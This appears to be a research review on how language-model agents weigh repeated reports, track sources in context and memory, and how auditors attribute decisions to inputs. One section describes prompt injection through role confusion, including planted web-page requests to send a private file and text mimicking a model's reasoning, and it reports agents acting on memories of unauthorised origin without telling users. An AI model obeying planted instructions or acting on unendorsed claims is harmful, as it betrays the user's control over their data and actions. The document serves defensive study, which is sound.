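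The evidence is limited because only five of the study's 14 clinical questions test this distinction on its own. Repeated calls with the same input measure how stable an answer is but don't add new cases, so GPT-5.5's 15 mistakes in 15 calls amount to three examples. The mistake also concerned a yes-or-no label, so the model's overall verdict on a drug could still have been right. Krishna and colleagues did not test the simplest remedy, which would be to have a model identify the trials first and then use its own answer.

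Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap between judging evidence and using it. Over more than ten million trials with twelve models, they measured how an outside suggestion changes a model's answer. For example, a calculator tool might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when it is 127. In logic problems, models that correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it still adopted that answer 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as evidence.

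They describe the change with a formula. If $q(y)$ is the probability the model gave to answer $y$ beforehand, its probability after evidence $e$ is

$$p(y\mid e)\;\propto\; q(y)^{w}\,\exp\phi_e(y),$$

where $\phi_e$ is zero for every answer except the suggested one. An ideal reasoner has $w=1$, but in arithmetic the models' values lay between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model initially favours 127 over 137 by 4 to 1. With $w=0.4$ its own opinion shrinks to about 1.7 to 1, and a fairly weak suggestion is then enough to reverse it.

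The odds a model initially gives an answer still have some influence, so models adopt a wrong answer more readily if they were already inclined towards it. This matters when one agent consults another that runs the same model. The second agent is likely to make the first one's typical mistakes, and the first can then treat the repeated error as independent confirmation.

### The comparison with people

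People neglect shared origins too. In Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), participants estimated an unknown number from the signals of four computers. They saw computer A's signal directly, and three intermediaries each reported the average of A's signal and that of a different computer. Participants could work out the four original signals and give each a weight of 25%. Simply averaging the four messages gives A's signal a weight of 62.5% and the other three 12.5% each.

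Many participants neglected the overlap, although most could do the arithmetic to correct for it. Directing their attention to the underlying signals changed their estimates considerably, much as labelling papers by trial changed GPT-5.5's answers.

People also show this gap between recognition and use. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found people equally confident in a conclusion whether it rested on several primary sources or on one that several reports had repeated. This held even for people who had just said that several sources were more convincing. None of these experiments gave people and language models the same task, so they can't show which are more prone to the mistake. But Shao, Rezaei and Kamali note in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) that findings like these are part of the reason for telling language models to count each source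 only once.

### What three related reports are worth

Shao and colleagues tested that instruction on problems with an exact correct answer. A hidden state is either 0 or 1, which could stand for a bridge that is open or closed. Two sources each form a view of it, and each view is right with probability $a$. Each source then issues three reports of its view, and every report has its own probability $e$ of stating the opposite. A single report is therefore right with probability

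$$r=a(1-e)+(1-a)e,$$

which the researchers held at 0.65 throughout. They varied only the dependence $\delta$, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source.

When $\delta$ is 0, the source's view is always right and each report independently misstates it 35% of the time, so the three reports are independent evidence even though they share a source. When $\delta$ is 1, the source's view is wrong 35% of the time and every report repeats it exactly, so the second and third reports are pure copies. The test also used values of 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.3, the source's view is right 74.9% of the time and each report misstates it 19.9% of the time.

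Suppose all three reports from one source say that the bridge is closed. The source's view may have been right, with three faithful reports, or wrong, with three misstatements. Adding these possibilities for a closed bridge and dividing by the same sum for an open one gives the factor by which the reports raise the odds of closure:

$$\frac{a(1-e)^3+(1-a)e^3}{(1-a)(1-e)^3+a\,e^3}.$$

For $\delta=0.3$ this is about 2.87, while one report alone gives 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 1.86, so the three together are equivalent to $\log 2.87/\log 1.86\approx 1.70$ independent reports. The table shows the result if all six reports say "closed" and the prior probability of closure was 0.5.

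| Dependence $\delta$ | Worth of three agreeing reports | Correct probability of closure | Counting each source once | Counting all six reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.976 | 0.775 | 0.976 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.892 | 0.775 | 0.976 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.829 | 0.775 | 0.976 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.976 |

Counting each source once is therefore right for pure copies. In every other row it discards evidence, because the later reports could have corrected an error in the first, as when several people read the same photograph of a river gauge.

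If a source's reports split two to one, the same calculation reduces to $r/(1-r)$ at every level of dependence below 1, so the three reports count as exactly one report for the majority side. The researchers tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source, but when a source's reports are split, the earliest is the minority report a third of the time. Counting one vote per source, for the majority of its reports, avoids this. The next table gives each rule's average squared distance from the correct probability over all possible sets of reports.

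| Rule | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.3$ | $\delta=0.6$ | $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest report from each source | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Majority of each source | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| All six reports as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |

When dependence is weak, using only the earliest report is worse than ignoring the problem altogether.

### The instruction to count each source once

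Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 such problems, 744 at each level of dependence. Each prompt included all the information needed for the calculation, namely the prior probability of the state, the source of every report, and the values of $a$, $e$, $r$ and $\delta$.

Without further instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 answered within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but two problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. When the prompt told them to count only the earliest report from each source, both followed the rule in all 2,976 problems. At $\delta=0$, this raised their average squared error by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.21 in the stated probability. The increase shrank as dependence grew and disappeared with pure copies, because the rule then gives the correct answer.

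The instruction affected Claude Haiku 5.5 differently. Without it, the model gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. It treated three pure copies as worth about 2.9 independent reports, when they were worth one. The instruction raised the model's squared error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by 0.030 when they were copies. It began to help somewhere between $\delta=0.3$ and $\delta=0.6$.

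GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed too close to the probability stated at the start. At $\delta=0$, the instruction lowered its squared error by 0.014, although its answer matched the rule in only 165 of 744 problems. In 164 of those, the rule gave the starting probability, which Luna often repeated anyway, so its gain didn't come from carrying out the rule exactly. At the other levels of dependence, its gain could not be distinguished from zero.

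At $\delta=0$, the two models that followed the instruction perfectly lost the most, and the model that followed it least was the only one to gain. A developer who checks only whether a model obeys the instruction would draw the wrong conclusion about the instruction's value.

The researchers also tried a milder note, in which they told the model that copies and rewordings add nothing and that it should neither overcount nor undercount other reports that share a source. The note did almost no harm to any model, but it helped less where help was most needed. With pure copies, it lowered Haiku's squared error by 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the strict instruction.

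### Why the results disagree

The studies seem to conflict most over paraphrases. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every lie when given three different wordings of it, while in a control by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol responded almost identically to a verbatim copy and a paraphrase. But that control labelled each paraphrase with its source report, so the models didn't have to discover the connection. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such label, and its acceptance rate fell to 36% when the researchers added a note identifying the three wordings as rewrites of one story.

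GPT-5.5's mistakes with medical papers show that a model may recognise a connection but not use it if the task doesn't direct it to. The prompts that produced nearly perfect answers stated the dependence as a number and asked for a probability, which turns the problem into a calculation. In a smaller exploratory test, Shao and colleagues replaced the values of $a$, $e$ and $\delta$ with a verbal description of how strongly the reports depended on each other. Opus then came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. Much of that fall was unavoidable because the prompt no longer contained the exact figures. Both models still adjusted their weights to the level of dependence, but ordinary news articles don't come with even a verbal description of it.

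Differences in how much the models could reason before answering may explain some of the differences in their results. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning turned off, though Haiku could still write out some working. In another exploratory test, Haiku was instructed to give only the answer, and its average output fell from 189 to 15 tokens (word fragments). It came within 0.001 of the correct answer on 75 of 998 problems, down from 375. This test ran later than the main one, so the new instruction may not be the only cause of the drop.

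A developer doesn't have to settle these conflicts to find out whether the instruction helps a particular agent. Let $Y$ be 1 if a claim turned out true and 0 if not, $q$ the probability the model gave it, and $b$ the correct probability on the evidence shown. On average,

$$E\big[(q-Y)^2\big]=b(1-b)+(q-b)^2.$$

The term $b(1-b)$ is the same with and without the instruction, so the developer can run the agent both ways on past cases with known outcomes and compare the average squared errors. The difference estimates how much closer the instruction brings the model to the correct probability, even though nobody knows $b$. Chance in the outcomes makes this estimate noisier than one based on exact answers, so the developer needs more cases. The developer also has to repeat the comparison whenever the model or the prompt changes, and to choose past cases with about the same mix of copies and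 separate reports that the agent will encounter in use.

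## What happens to sources in a language-model agent's context and memory?

The experiments on repeated reports usually named a source beside each report. A working agent has to find the source in its context (the text a language model reads before it writes) or in notes it kept from earlier sessions. The context marks who supplied each part, but the model may respond more to how the text sounds than to those marks, and the notes often don't record who supplied the information.

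### Role markers in one stream of text

The software around a language model stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. The role usually identifies the message as the developer's standing instructions (the system role), the user's input, a tool's result, the model's private reasoning or the model's reply. The software converts this list into a single stream of tokens for the model to read. Special tokens mark where each message begins and what role it has. OpenAI provides a library that does this conversion for its gpt-oss models.

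In the model's token stream, the word "closed" becomes the same token whether a user typed it or a web page contained it. The role marker may be thousands of tokens earlier, and how well the model connects it with the word depends on its training.

Developers also want the roles to determine how much authority an instruction has. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives each instruction an authority level, which determines which one the model should follow when two conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an early version of these rules, which required the model to treat any instructions in a tool's output as information. An agent that reads "Close the northern crossing" on a web page should therefore treat it as evidence that somebody wants the crossing closed, but should not act on it.

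A message's role records only roughly where its content came from. Data from a river gauge, a news site and a second agent all reach the model as tool results, so only the text of each result can distinguish them. Saved notes have no standard role, so the developer has to choose one. In *Position, Role or Label?*, a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) sent each saved note as a user message with a label. With this design, a claim saved from a web page can come back a week later in a message with the user's role.

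### When style outweighs the marker

In an ordinary conversation, a user's message both has the user marker and sounds like a user. To separate the two, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* trained the probes described earlier on 1,250 passages of ordinary web text per model, varying only the marker. Each probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state and returns a probability for each role for any later token.

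The researchers first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, processed by gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the passages of private reasoning an 85% average probability of being the model's own reasoning. That average was 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with the entire conversation marked as coming from the user. The researchers then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool results. In four models, the probes still gave those messages a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user, and at most a 20% probability of coming from a tool.

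Cues other than style also compete with the marker. A plain sentence claiming that the user wrote the following text shifted the probes towards the user role. Position mattered most for the developer's instructions. The further a token was from the start of the input, the less the model represented it as system text, and inserting extra system markers made no difference.

This weakens a defence that many agents rely on. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping that the model will obey them. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a planted request to send a private file elsewhere. Only the text around the request varied. The agent complied 2% of the time when the probe gave the request the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time when the probe gave it the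 highest.

A separate test gives better evidence that style is a cause. The researchers took planted text that imitated a model's private reasoning and had another model rewrite it in a neutral style without changing its argument. Compliance fell from 61% to 10%.

Training a model to recognise known attacks helps, but the model remains vulnerable to attacks phrased in new ways. It may also treat the same request as an attack when the real user makes it. The probe results come from four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the relative influence of style and marker may differ in the largest current systems.

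There is also evidence that models can represent a text's role independently of its form. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) gave each of two small models 1,440 prompts that presented the same commands either as requests or as data, and either plainly or in quotation marks. The strictest test reversed the pairing of role and format between training the probe and testing it, so a probe that relied on the quotation marks would have failed. Given one request and one piece of data at random, the probe ranked them correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 51% for a baseline that used only structural features. But in these prompts, the wording of the message itself conveyed the role. The result is compatible with role confusion if models pick up a role from wording more readily than from a marker.

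The behaviour of models also suggests this. Laddha and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 agents to write 1,080 scenarios in which up to five sources give instructions that cannot all be followed in one reply. In one trial, the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note each asked for a different way to capitalise the name of a data field, and Qwen3-8B followed the tool result.

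The researchers also sent the operator's policy in two forms, as a real system message and as a user message with a label naming the operator. They tested 14 open-weight models, most both with and without reasoning, for a total of 26 combinations. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every combination followed the policy less often when it came first as a system message than when it came first as labelled user text, by 6 to 49 percentage points. With the policy in the system role, however, the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system messages above user messages, still followed it in most of the conflicts on which they acted.

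When a user's instruction and a saved note conflicted within one message, models followed whichever came first 72% to 95% of the time. When the two arrived in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. Models mentioned the conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of their replies to two-way conflicts, so a user would rarely learn that the agent had chosen between sources.

### Two conversations, one memory

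If an agent keeps no memory between tasks, a mistake about who is speaking ends with the conversation. But Ding and colleagues point out that stored information can influence behaviour long afterwards. A remembered preference can silently fill in a detail of a later action, and a summary written months ago can override newer evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily.

Role markers disappear during consolidation, the step that rewrites a history as short notes. Suppose the user writes, "I live in Seattle," in one conversation. In another, the user doesn't mention where they live, but the agent opens a document in which a third party reports that the user lives in Seattle. During the conversations, the markers distinguish the two claims, because one is in a user message and the other is in a tool result. When a language model then reads each history and writes a note for later use,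 it may write "The user lives in Seattle" both times.

A month later, the user asks the agent to complete their profile. The software retrieves the note, and the agent fills in Seattle. The user supplied that detail in only one of the two cases, and the agent cannot tell from the note which case it is in.

People who write consolidation prompts often ask for text that omits its sources. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), the instructions for reading the history include "Do not depend on how its messages were produced or classified." They also tell the model to record what the agent knows about a subject rather than how the agent learned it. Later rounds keep this knowledge without reassessing its worth, although a later statement may revise it. A claim that has lost its source could therefore survive many rewrites.

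*PSD* (2026) uses a prompt to merge a new memory with an old one "seamlessly" into one value when both concern the same fact. If the old value came from the user and the new one from a web page, the merged value has two origins. The prompt's output format includes the value, a short index and some search cues, but no field for either source.

Repeated rewriting can also damage the content. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that kept condensing their experience into notes improved briefly or levelled off, then got worse. Some ended up performing worse than the same agents with no memory. The researchers traced the damage to the condensing step by varying how the agents condensed the same experience.

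### How often memories gain authority

Zhan and colleagues built AuthMem-Bench to measure how often consolidation gives a claim more authority than its source had. They inserted seven kinds of claim into each of 50 customer-service histories from airlines, shops and telephone companies, which made 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair have the same claim and the same later task. The user makes the claim in one, while in the other it comes from a source that can't authorise the task, and the user never endorses it.

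In one pair, the user asks about an airline's cancellation policy. In the first version, the user also says that their home city is Asterhaven. In the second, the city appears only in a third-party report at the end of the tool's answer. The researchers invented the city, so an agent that later enters "Asterhaven" in a form must have taken it from memory.

Seven language models then consolidated every conversation under seven prompts. Five of the prompts adapt the instructions of existing memory products to a common format, so the results apply to those instructions, not to the complete products. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, checked whether each resulting memory kept the claim and whether it upgraded the claim, for example by turning a third-party report into a plain fact about the user.

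Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and prompt. On average, the memories upgraded 17.8% of the unauthorised claims, though the rate depended heavily on the kind of claim.

| Unauthorised source | What an upgraded memory presents | Claims kept | Claims upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party report about the user | A fact about the user | 54.6% | 39.1% |
| Outside procedure | A standing rule | 40.0% | 34.2% |
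| Unendorsed operational claim | An operational fact | 21.3% | 16.6% |
| Mixture of user and tool evidence | An unqualified fact or rule | 19.3% | 16.0% |
| Assistant's suggestion | The user's decision | 27.4% | 13.0% |
| Outside suggestion | The user's preference | 15.8% | 3.3% |
| Option reported by a tool | The user's intention | 3.4% | 2.4% |

The Seattle case belongs to the top row, where upgrades were most common. Models were much better at distinguishing an outside suggestion from the user's own preference, and upgraded only about one in five of the suggestions they kept.

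The judge's errors probably have little effect on these figures. Two other models re-examined 8,686 of its judgments, chosen to include the doubtful ones, and using the majority verdict would raise the average from 17.8% to 18.0%. However, each combination ran only once, so the results don't show how much they would vary between runs.

### Omission can look like safety

The models omitted 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, upgraded 17.8% and kept only 8.2% with the limits of the source intact. Of the claims they kept, which were the only ones they could upgrade, the models upgraded about two in three.

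GPT-5.5 had the lowest average upgrade rate, 5.2%, but it kept only 11.2% of the unauthorised claims and upgraded nearly half of the ones it kept. It also dropped 45% of the claims that users made themselves. The only combination without upgrades was GPT-5.5 with a prompt that limited memories to user and assistant messages, and this combination omitted all 350 unauthorised claims.

Two of the prompts had almost equal upgrade rates, but the models preserved the source's limits much more often under one than the other. The first prompt told the model to write plain declarative sentences and add no provenance, and its upgrade rate was 16.4%. The second, adapted from a product called LangMem, told the model to mark reported or uncertain information as such, and its rate was 16.0%. Under the first prompt, the models preserved the source's limits in 18 of the 419 unauthorised claims they kept.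 Under the LangMem prompt, they did so in 438 of 831.

Zhan and colleagues marked the claim in each conversation and told the models to store it, so that failures to store the claim would not affect the comparison. In a further version, they also told the models to record who had spoken, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim.

| Instruction | Unauthorised claims kept | Unauthorised claims upgraded | Authorised claims kept |
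|---|---|---|---|
| Store whatever is durable and useful | 25.3% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Also store the marked claim | 83.5% | 55.8% | 98.2% |
| Also preserve speaker, uncertainty and endorsement | 82.5% | 9.9% | 98.6% |

The instruction about speaker and endorsement removed most of the upgrades without making the models forget more. It also changed which models looked safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest upgrade rate across the seven original prompts (30.4%) but the lowest under the new instruction (0.6%). GPT-5.4 mini went from the second lowest rate (6.0%) to the highest (29.7%). Its low rate in the main test had come largely from leaving claims out.

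Zhan and colleagues' analysis only partly supports their conclusion that the main weakness lies in the language model. Across the 49 combinations, the choice of model accounts for 63% of the variation in upgrade rates and the prompt for 21%. For the share of unauthorised claims kept with their limits intact, the prompt accounts for 66% and the model for 20%. Developers who want an agent's memory to keep third-party reports as third-party reports can therefore do a good deal by rewriting the prompt. How much is uncertain, because the researchers tested the new instruction only together with a marked claim, and the important claims in ordinary conversations aren't marked.

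### Acting on a memory without a source

An upgraded memory does harm only if the agent acts on it. To measure this separately, the researchers wrote the memories themselves and gave them to the seven models with a request that left out one detail, such as the home city. They counted an action only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right values. Such a call was correct if the user had made the claim and unauthorised if not.

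| Memory given to the model | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with the correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with both the description and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
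| Claim with the most restrictive label every time | 5.1% | 5.1% |

With the claim alone, the two rates had to be nearly equal, because the model received the same memory and the same request in both versions of a pair. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't have told them apart. The 50.3% measures how readily models act on a memory of unknown origin. The models could have avoided every unauthorised action by asking the user first, but they would then have asked in the authorised cases too. The general warning similarly halved both authorised and unauthorised actions.

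Describing the source in words reduced unauthorised actions based on outside suggestions from 48% to 19%, but reduced those based on outside procedures only from 59% to 54%. A label was far more effective for six of the seven models. GPT-5.4 mini still took the unauthorised action in 33.1% of cases with a label, and in 13.4% with both a label and a description.

The prompts that used labels also explained what each label permitted, but the prompts with the wording "A third-party report says" gave no such explanation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the explanation rather than from the labels.

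### Adding labels automatically

Those labels came from the researchers, who knew the right answers. In the last test, Zhan and colleagues had software produce the labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories, and for each one, Qwen3.7-Max read the original conversation and picked the message that had established the claim. A few lines of ordinary code turned that message's role into a label and stored it with the memory. Gemini then handled the later request.

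The agent took the unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with the predicted labels. It completed 139 of the 350 authorised tasks without labels and 140 with them. On the 70 pairs that the researchers had not used to choose the models, unauthorised actions fell from 10 to none, and completed tasks stayed at 20.

The starting figure of 16.9% is lower than 50.3% mainly because Gemini had stored only 139 of the 350 unauthorised claims. It acted on 42.4% of those it had stored. It had also failed to store 94 of the 350 claims that users had made themselves, and labels cannot recover these.

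The observed rate was zero in 350 pairs, but the true rate may be higher. The pairs come from only 50 histories, and the researchers calculate that the result is compatible with a rate of up to 7.1%. The predicted labels agreed with another model's for 98.7% of 4,453 memories, but 26 of the predicted labels were too permissive.

Qwen could choose the right message because it had the whole conversation. If the agent deletes the conversation before the model makes that choice, a reader can't tell from the sentence "The user lives in Seattle" who said it, unless the memory also stores a link to the original message.

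A label in the prompt is also just text, so it works only if the model follows it. The benchmark assumes that an attacker can't alter the labels, the stored memories or the user's own messages. Because a text's style can easily override a role marker, a developer might prefer to have ordinary code check the label before any consequential action.

### True claims and authorised claims

As in the flood example, a source's accuracy is separate from its authority. A user who moved to Portland last month might, out of habit, ask the agent to save "Seattle" as their city. A fact-checker would reject this change because it is false, although the user authorised it. The same fact-checker would approve a correct address from a hotel's records that the user never endorsed.

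Combining sources can also strengthen evidence without creating authority. Ten independent documents could make it almost certain that the user lives in Seattle, but they don't replace the user's consent. An agent that stores only a probability can't record the difference between evidence and authority.

AuthMem-Bench assigns authority by source, using a fixed rule. User statements are authorised. Assistant statements are attested, which means that the agent may record them as assertions but not as the user's wishes. Tool results are unendorsed, so the agent may keep them as background but can't base a protected action on them without the user's approval. Zhan and colleagues present these labels as a deployment's choice rather than a natural ranking. Even authorised claims remain subject to separate rules on privacy or confirmation.

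The rule fits customer service, where most decisions belong to the customer. It would fail in the flooded town if the duty dispatcher's orders reached the agent through a tool that transcribes radio messages, while drivers typed into the chat as users. The agent would then treat the dispatcher's order to close a route as unendorsed and a driver's rumour as authorised. The predicted labels' high accuracy wouldn't prevent this, because it measures only whether the software found the message with the right role. A similar problem arises when a user pastes a stranger's letter into the chat, because the stranger's claims then carry the user's role.

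## Can an auditor find out afterwards where a belief came from?

Suppose the flood agent sent an ambulance on the long detour because it believed the bridge was closed, but it was open all night. The next morning an auditor wants to know which inputs supported the decision, and whether the agent would have made it without a particular source, such as the news-agency story. She also wants to know whether the error came from the camera, the news agency, the second agent or the language model.

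The operator has kept a plain log of everything the agent received and produced. The auditor can read each input in the log and judge whether it gives a reason to think the bridge was closed. If the log is complete, she can also rule out any source that isn't in it. But she can't tell which of the supporting inputs the model used. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports the outcome, and a plain log records only what happened.

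An auditor can't tell from the log what the agent would have done without the agency story, because that run never took place. She has to run the same version of the model again without the story. It's also hard to tell from the log where the error arose. If every input was true, the agent itself made the mistake, but a false input doesn't prove that the input caused it, because the agent may have ignored that input and gone wrong in some other way. To locate the error, she needs the result of each intermediate step. Investigators of the Tempe crash could tell which sensor each classification came from because the car had logged its classifications as it drove.

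### Removing a source and measuring the change

Attribution means working out which inputs an output or belief rests on. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds inputs that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds inputs that caused the model to make it. The results differ when a model misreads an input. If a driver writes that the bridge "was shut for an hour yesterday" and the agent reports that it is shut now, the driver's message caused the report but doesn't support it.

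ContextCite, the method they propose, looks for causes by removing parts of the context. It splits the context into sentences, deletes a random selection of them and has the model calculate how probable its original answer would be given the rest. The model doesn't write a new answer, so chance differences between two answers don't affect the result. After several such deletions, the method fits a simple formula:

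$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if not, $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. If adding a sentence raises the answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.95, regardless of which other sentences are present, that sentence's weight is about 2.9.

An older method, leave-one-out, deletes each sentence in turn and reruns the model, so a context of 98 sentences takes 98 runs. ContextCite needed 32 for the same context length, because it assumes that most sentences have no effect and sets their weights to zero. The researchers tested it on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections. With 32 runs, it identified influential sentences at least as well as leave-one-out and the other methods they compared. When an attacker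 had planted an instruction in the context and the model obeyed it, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential more than 95% of the time.

### Reading the model's attention

Removing parts of the input to see what changes takes dozens of extra model runs for each statement the auditor wants to explain. Another method needs less computation because it uses numbers the model calculates anyway. For each new token, parts of the model called attention heads distribute weight over earlier tokens, and a high weight suggests that the model drew on that token. But averaging the weights over all heads is unreliable. In the ContextCite tests, averaging worked nearly as well as removal for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

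One reason is that the heads do different things. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a model using a match report to answer a question about the shortest of a player's three field goals. One head gave high weight to the three distances in the report, while two others focused mostly on unrelated words. The paper's method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. It deletes random parts of the context in training examples, and chooses a coefficient for each head so that the weighted sum of attention predicts the effect of the deletions. To explain a new answer, it only has to combine that answer's attention weights. AT2 was about as accurate as making deletions for every answer, and needed several times less computation. But its accuracy is also judged by deletions, so it is not designed to detect an influence that they miss.

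### Why copies hide a source

Deleting a source may not reveal its influence if the context contains a copy of it. Suppose the agent has two copies of the agency story and no other report on the bridge, and either copy is enough to convince it. Deleting one copy doesn't change the agent's conclusion, so leave-one-out gives both copies a score of 0. Each score correctly shows that the agent would have reached the same conclusion without that copy. But an auditor who concludes that the agent didn't rely on the agency is wrong, because if both copies were deleted, the agent would have had no reason to close the route.

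The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, avoids the zeros. It imagines the sources arriving one at a time in random order and credits each with the change it makes on arrival, averaged over all possible orders. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, give the formula

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|N|-|C|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr],$$

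where $N$ is the set of all sources. In this example, $v(C)$ is 1 if the agent would reach its conclusion from the sources in $C$ alone, and 0 if it wouldn't. Whichever copy arrives first changes the conclusion and the second changes nothing. Each copy is first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

Copies distort the Shapley value in a different way. Suppose the agent has three copies of the agency story and one message from a driver who has seen the barrier himself, and any one of the four would convince it. The first report to arrive gets all the credit, and the Shapley value averages this over every possible order of arrival, so each report gets 1/4. The agency story gets 3/4 of the credit in total and the driver 1/4. With nine copies, the agency's share would be 90%. Han and colleagues prove that a participant can gain credit under the Shapley value by copying its contribution and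 posing as several participants.

If the auditor groups the reports by evidence root, she has two sources instead of four, and each gets 1/2. She can also delete all three copies together to see what the agent would have done without the agency. It would still have closed the route, because of the driver.

ContextCite's random deletions produce a mixture of these results. If we ignore its logarithmic scale and its preference for zero weights, a source's score is the average outcome when the source is present minus the average when it is absent. A report that is enough to convince the agent scores 1 if it has no copies and 1/2 if it has one. In the example with four reports, the agent is convinced whenever a given report is present and in 7/8 of the cases when it is absent, so each report scores only 1/8, and an auditor who looks for high scores could overlook all four.

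Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the auditor needs the model's response to every possible subset of the sources. Twenty documents have more than a million subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) says that the calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents, and that documents collected for the same question tend to overlap.

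*MaxShapley* (2025) divides the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. It values a set of sources by the best support any of them gives each point, which makes the exact Shapley values quick to calculate. But these scores measure support, so a source can be credited for agreeing with the answer even if the model never used it.

### Copies in real documents

A fact can appear several times even within one document, as when a report shows a figure in a chart and repeats it in the summary. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in two standard collections of questions about long documents. The collections mark the passage that contains each answer, and the study looked for other passages that gave the same fact. It found at least one for 19.5% of the questions in the main test sample from one collection. Repetition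 was most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had an answer that also appeared in another passage.

The language model Claude did the original annotation. Two people then rechecked 60 questions and found that Claude had missed some copies. Correcting for these would raise the share for that collection to between 30% and 33%, although the correction is based on few questions.

The researchers then tested whether hiding the marked passage would reveal that a model relied on it. They gave four models six pages at a time, including the marked passage and at least one copy, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. They first hid only the marked passage, then hid every passage they had found that stated the fact. For comparison, they hid the marked passage for facts that appeared to be stated only once.

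| Model | Still correct with the marked passage covered | Still correct with every known copy covered | Facts without a copy, passage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, covering only one passage would have made it look unnecessary, although the answer failed once every copy was gone. Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on the same pages with the text-only model. When a copy was present, the marked passage received about a third of the score it received without copies, while all the copies together received about as much as a single passage without copies. ContextCite therefore divided the credit among the copies, much as in the bridge example.

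The masking results come from only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, on questions the researchers chose because a copy existed. GPT-6.1 Sol and InternVL3 also failed a check the researchers had set in advance, because they still gave too many of these answers when the only known passage was covered. In most of these cases, the fact was still visible somewhere the search had missed.

An auditor without an annotated document could use software to look for the copies. The researchers had a model state the fact, search for passages that might repeat it and check each one. Covering the passages it accepted closed 78% of the gap between covering one passage and covering them all. But even with a perfect search, if two passages state the same fact and either is enough, covering either or both can't show which one the model read.

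The model's weights can also hold a copy of a fact, and an auditor can't delete that one. Deleting the passage that states the fact may therefore change nothing, and the passage then gets the same low score as an irrelevant one. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 questions, they then built a context with three passages from that collection and three from another left out of the extra training.

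Trinh and colleagues adapted four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to label each passage as already in the model's weights or new to the model. The scores did not separate the two groups. The labels are only approximate, because the models may have seen some of the supposedly new material in their original training. Even so, an auditor can't conclude from a low score that a document was irrelevant.

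### Tracing an answer back turn by turn

An agent can also create copies as it works. If it reads the agency story and writes "bridge closed" in its own notes, its later decision may depend only on the notes. Deleting the story from the final context then does not change the decision, even though the notes would not exist without the story. An attribution method applied once to the final decision will identify the notes but not the story they came from.

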